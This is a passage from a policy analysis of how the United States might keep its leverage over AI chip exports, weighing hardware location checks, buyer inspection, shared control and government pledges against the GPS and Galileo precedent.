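AI may shorten the period of leverage. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research and development, and sees this as one reason the leader's advantage will grow. But it also estimates that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so Chinese engineers would get similar help a little later. One AI Futures Project forecaster thinks automated hardware research would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to go from automating coding to matching top experts at almost everything. If AI halved the length of a 12-year programme that began in 2027, the programme would finish in 2033, about when the embedded switch became widespread.

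AI would probably help with design sooner than with manufacturing, which is what holds China back. It may suggest better production methods, but engineers would still have to test each one in a factory.

### Designs and promises meant to keep buyers

A supplier can also make its leverage last longer by giving buyers less reason to leave. In the calculation, slowing the fall in dependency from 15 to 12 percentage points a year raises the total by a quarter, from 1.63 to 2.04 dependency-years. Several proposals try to give buyers less reason to leave, and the history of GPS gives some idea of how buyers would respond.

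Location checks without shutdown do not stop owners from using their chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest a less intrusive version in which the chip measures its distance from a trusted server without identifying itself, and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Some buyers may still object to the check. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a comment from an American technology trade group published in DQIndia, accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would push core customers towards alternatives.

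The group represents companies that the mandate would burden. Still, foreign governments did dislike depending on the American military for navigation. Few of them built their own system, so a location check alone seems unlikely to drive many buyers away. However, GPS had no equivalent check, so its history doesn't test this.

Inspection by the buyer would help most against fear of a hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that experts from rival states review every choice in the design of a chip's security parts together, and test finished devices at random. If inspectors take apart one device in 1,000, the chance that they catch at least one in a batch of 1,000 tampered devices is

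$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.63$$

For a 95 per cent chance, the batch would have to contain about 3,000 tampered devices. Rivals who did not trust each other's parts could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. That would stop either side from secretly weakening the controls, but either side could also lock the chip by making its own processor disagree.

Inspection would not have kept Europe reliant on GPS. Selective availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals, was public, and anyone could measure it. Europe objected to US control of GPS, which no inspection could change. Inspection might do more to keep a buyer like China, if its regulator was sincere in accusing Nvidia of hiding an off-switch in its chips.

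Shared control directly addresses the European complaint. Petrie and colleagues propose a scheme in which several states would have to approve any change to the rules that chips enforce. States could also bind only their own chips, for a fixed time and on condition that rivals did the same, so that no state could switch off another's chips. The scheme would also list uses that no authority could ever block, such as running an approved model on a small cluster.

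That list should substantially reduce the motive to build. In the earlier calculation, a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $30 billion made protection worth $12 billion over 20 years, enough to justify a $10 billion programme. If the guaranteed uses preserved two-thirds of the value, protection would be worth only $4 billion. Selective availability similarly always left civilian users a signal good to about 100 metres, and most states accepted this. However, Petrie and colleagues warn that it would be difficult to fix mistakes in a list that nobody can withdraw.

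Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a rough test of shared control. Member states that had a vote in it did not build their own systems, and Britain planned one only after it lost its place in the programme. This is encouraging, but those states paid for the satellites together and belonged to the same union. Rival powers would have fewer reasons to stay in a shared system.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make chips could leave by producing ones without the controls. They estimate that an agreement could nevertheless hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that followed, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in it, and did not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Counting defeat and catastrophe as zero and the existing balance as 1, such a state could expect

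$$0.75\times0.9\times1.5\approx1.01$$

or about what it already had. The designs would also take several years to develop, so like the embedded switch they would miss a danger that peaked in 2028.

Pledges are quicker, but Washington made and kept two about GPS selective availability, and no rival stopped building its own satellite navigation system. Chavez explains that a pledge on AI might also disappoint because the power to cut off foreign customers rests on permanent laws, while the next administration can drop a promise not to use it.

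A company's assurances are even less reliable. Microsoft told the British parliament that the International Criminal Court itself chose to disconnect its prosecutor's email, but according to Chavez, the company has since corrected that statement. Reports had indicated that Microsoft warned the court to cut the prosecutor off or lose service entirely.

The American assurance to the United Arab Emirates, which officials called "ironclad", promises continued access to chips as long as the country meets its security terms. Chavez wants Congress eventually to write broader limits on cutoffs into law for allies and trusted partners. Under that law, Washington could cut them off only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology to banned users. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would keep essential services such as health care running.

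Some evidence suggests that allies would accept such terms. After the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, allied leaders reportedly discussed a channel to restore access for vetted governments and firms. Europe also asked for guarantees about GPS in 1998, and a firm guarantee might have changed some minds in the governments that doubted Galileo would pay for itself.

Washington would give up little by pledging not to switch off allies' chips, because it has few reasons to switch them off. But the June order cut off allies without naming any country, so a useful pledge would have to cover general withdrawals as well as deliberate threats.
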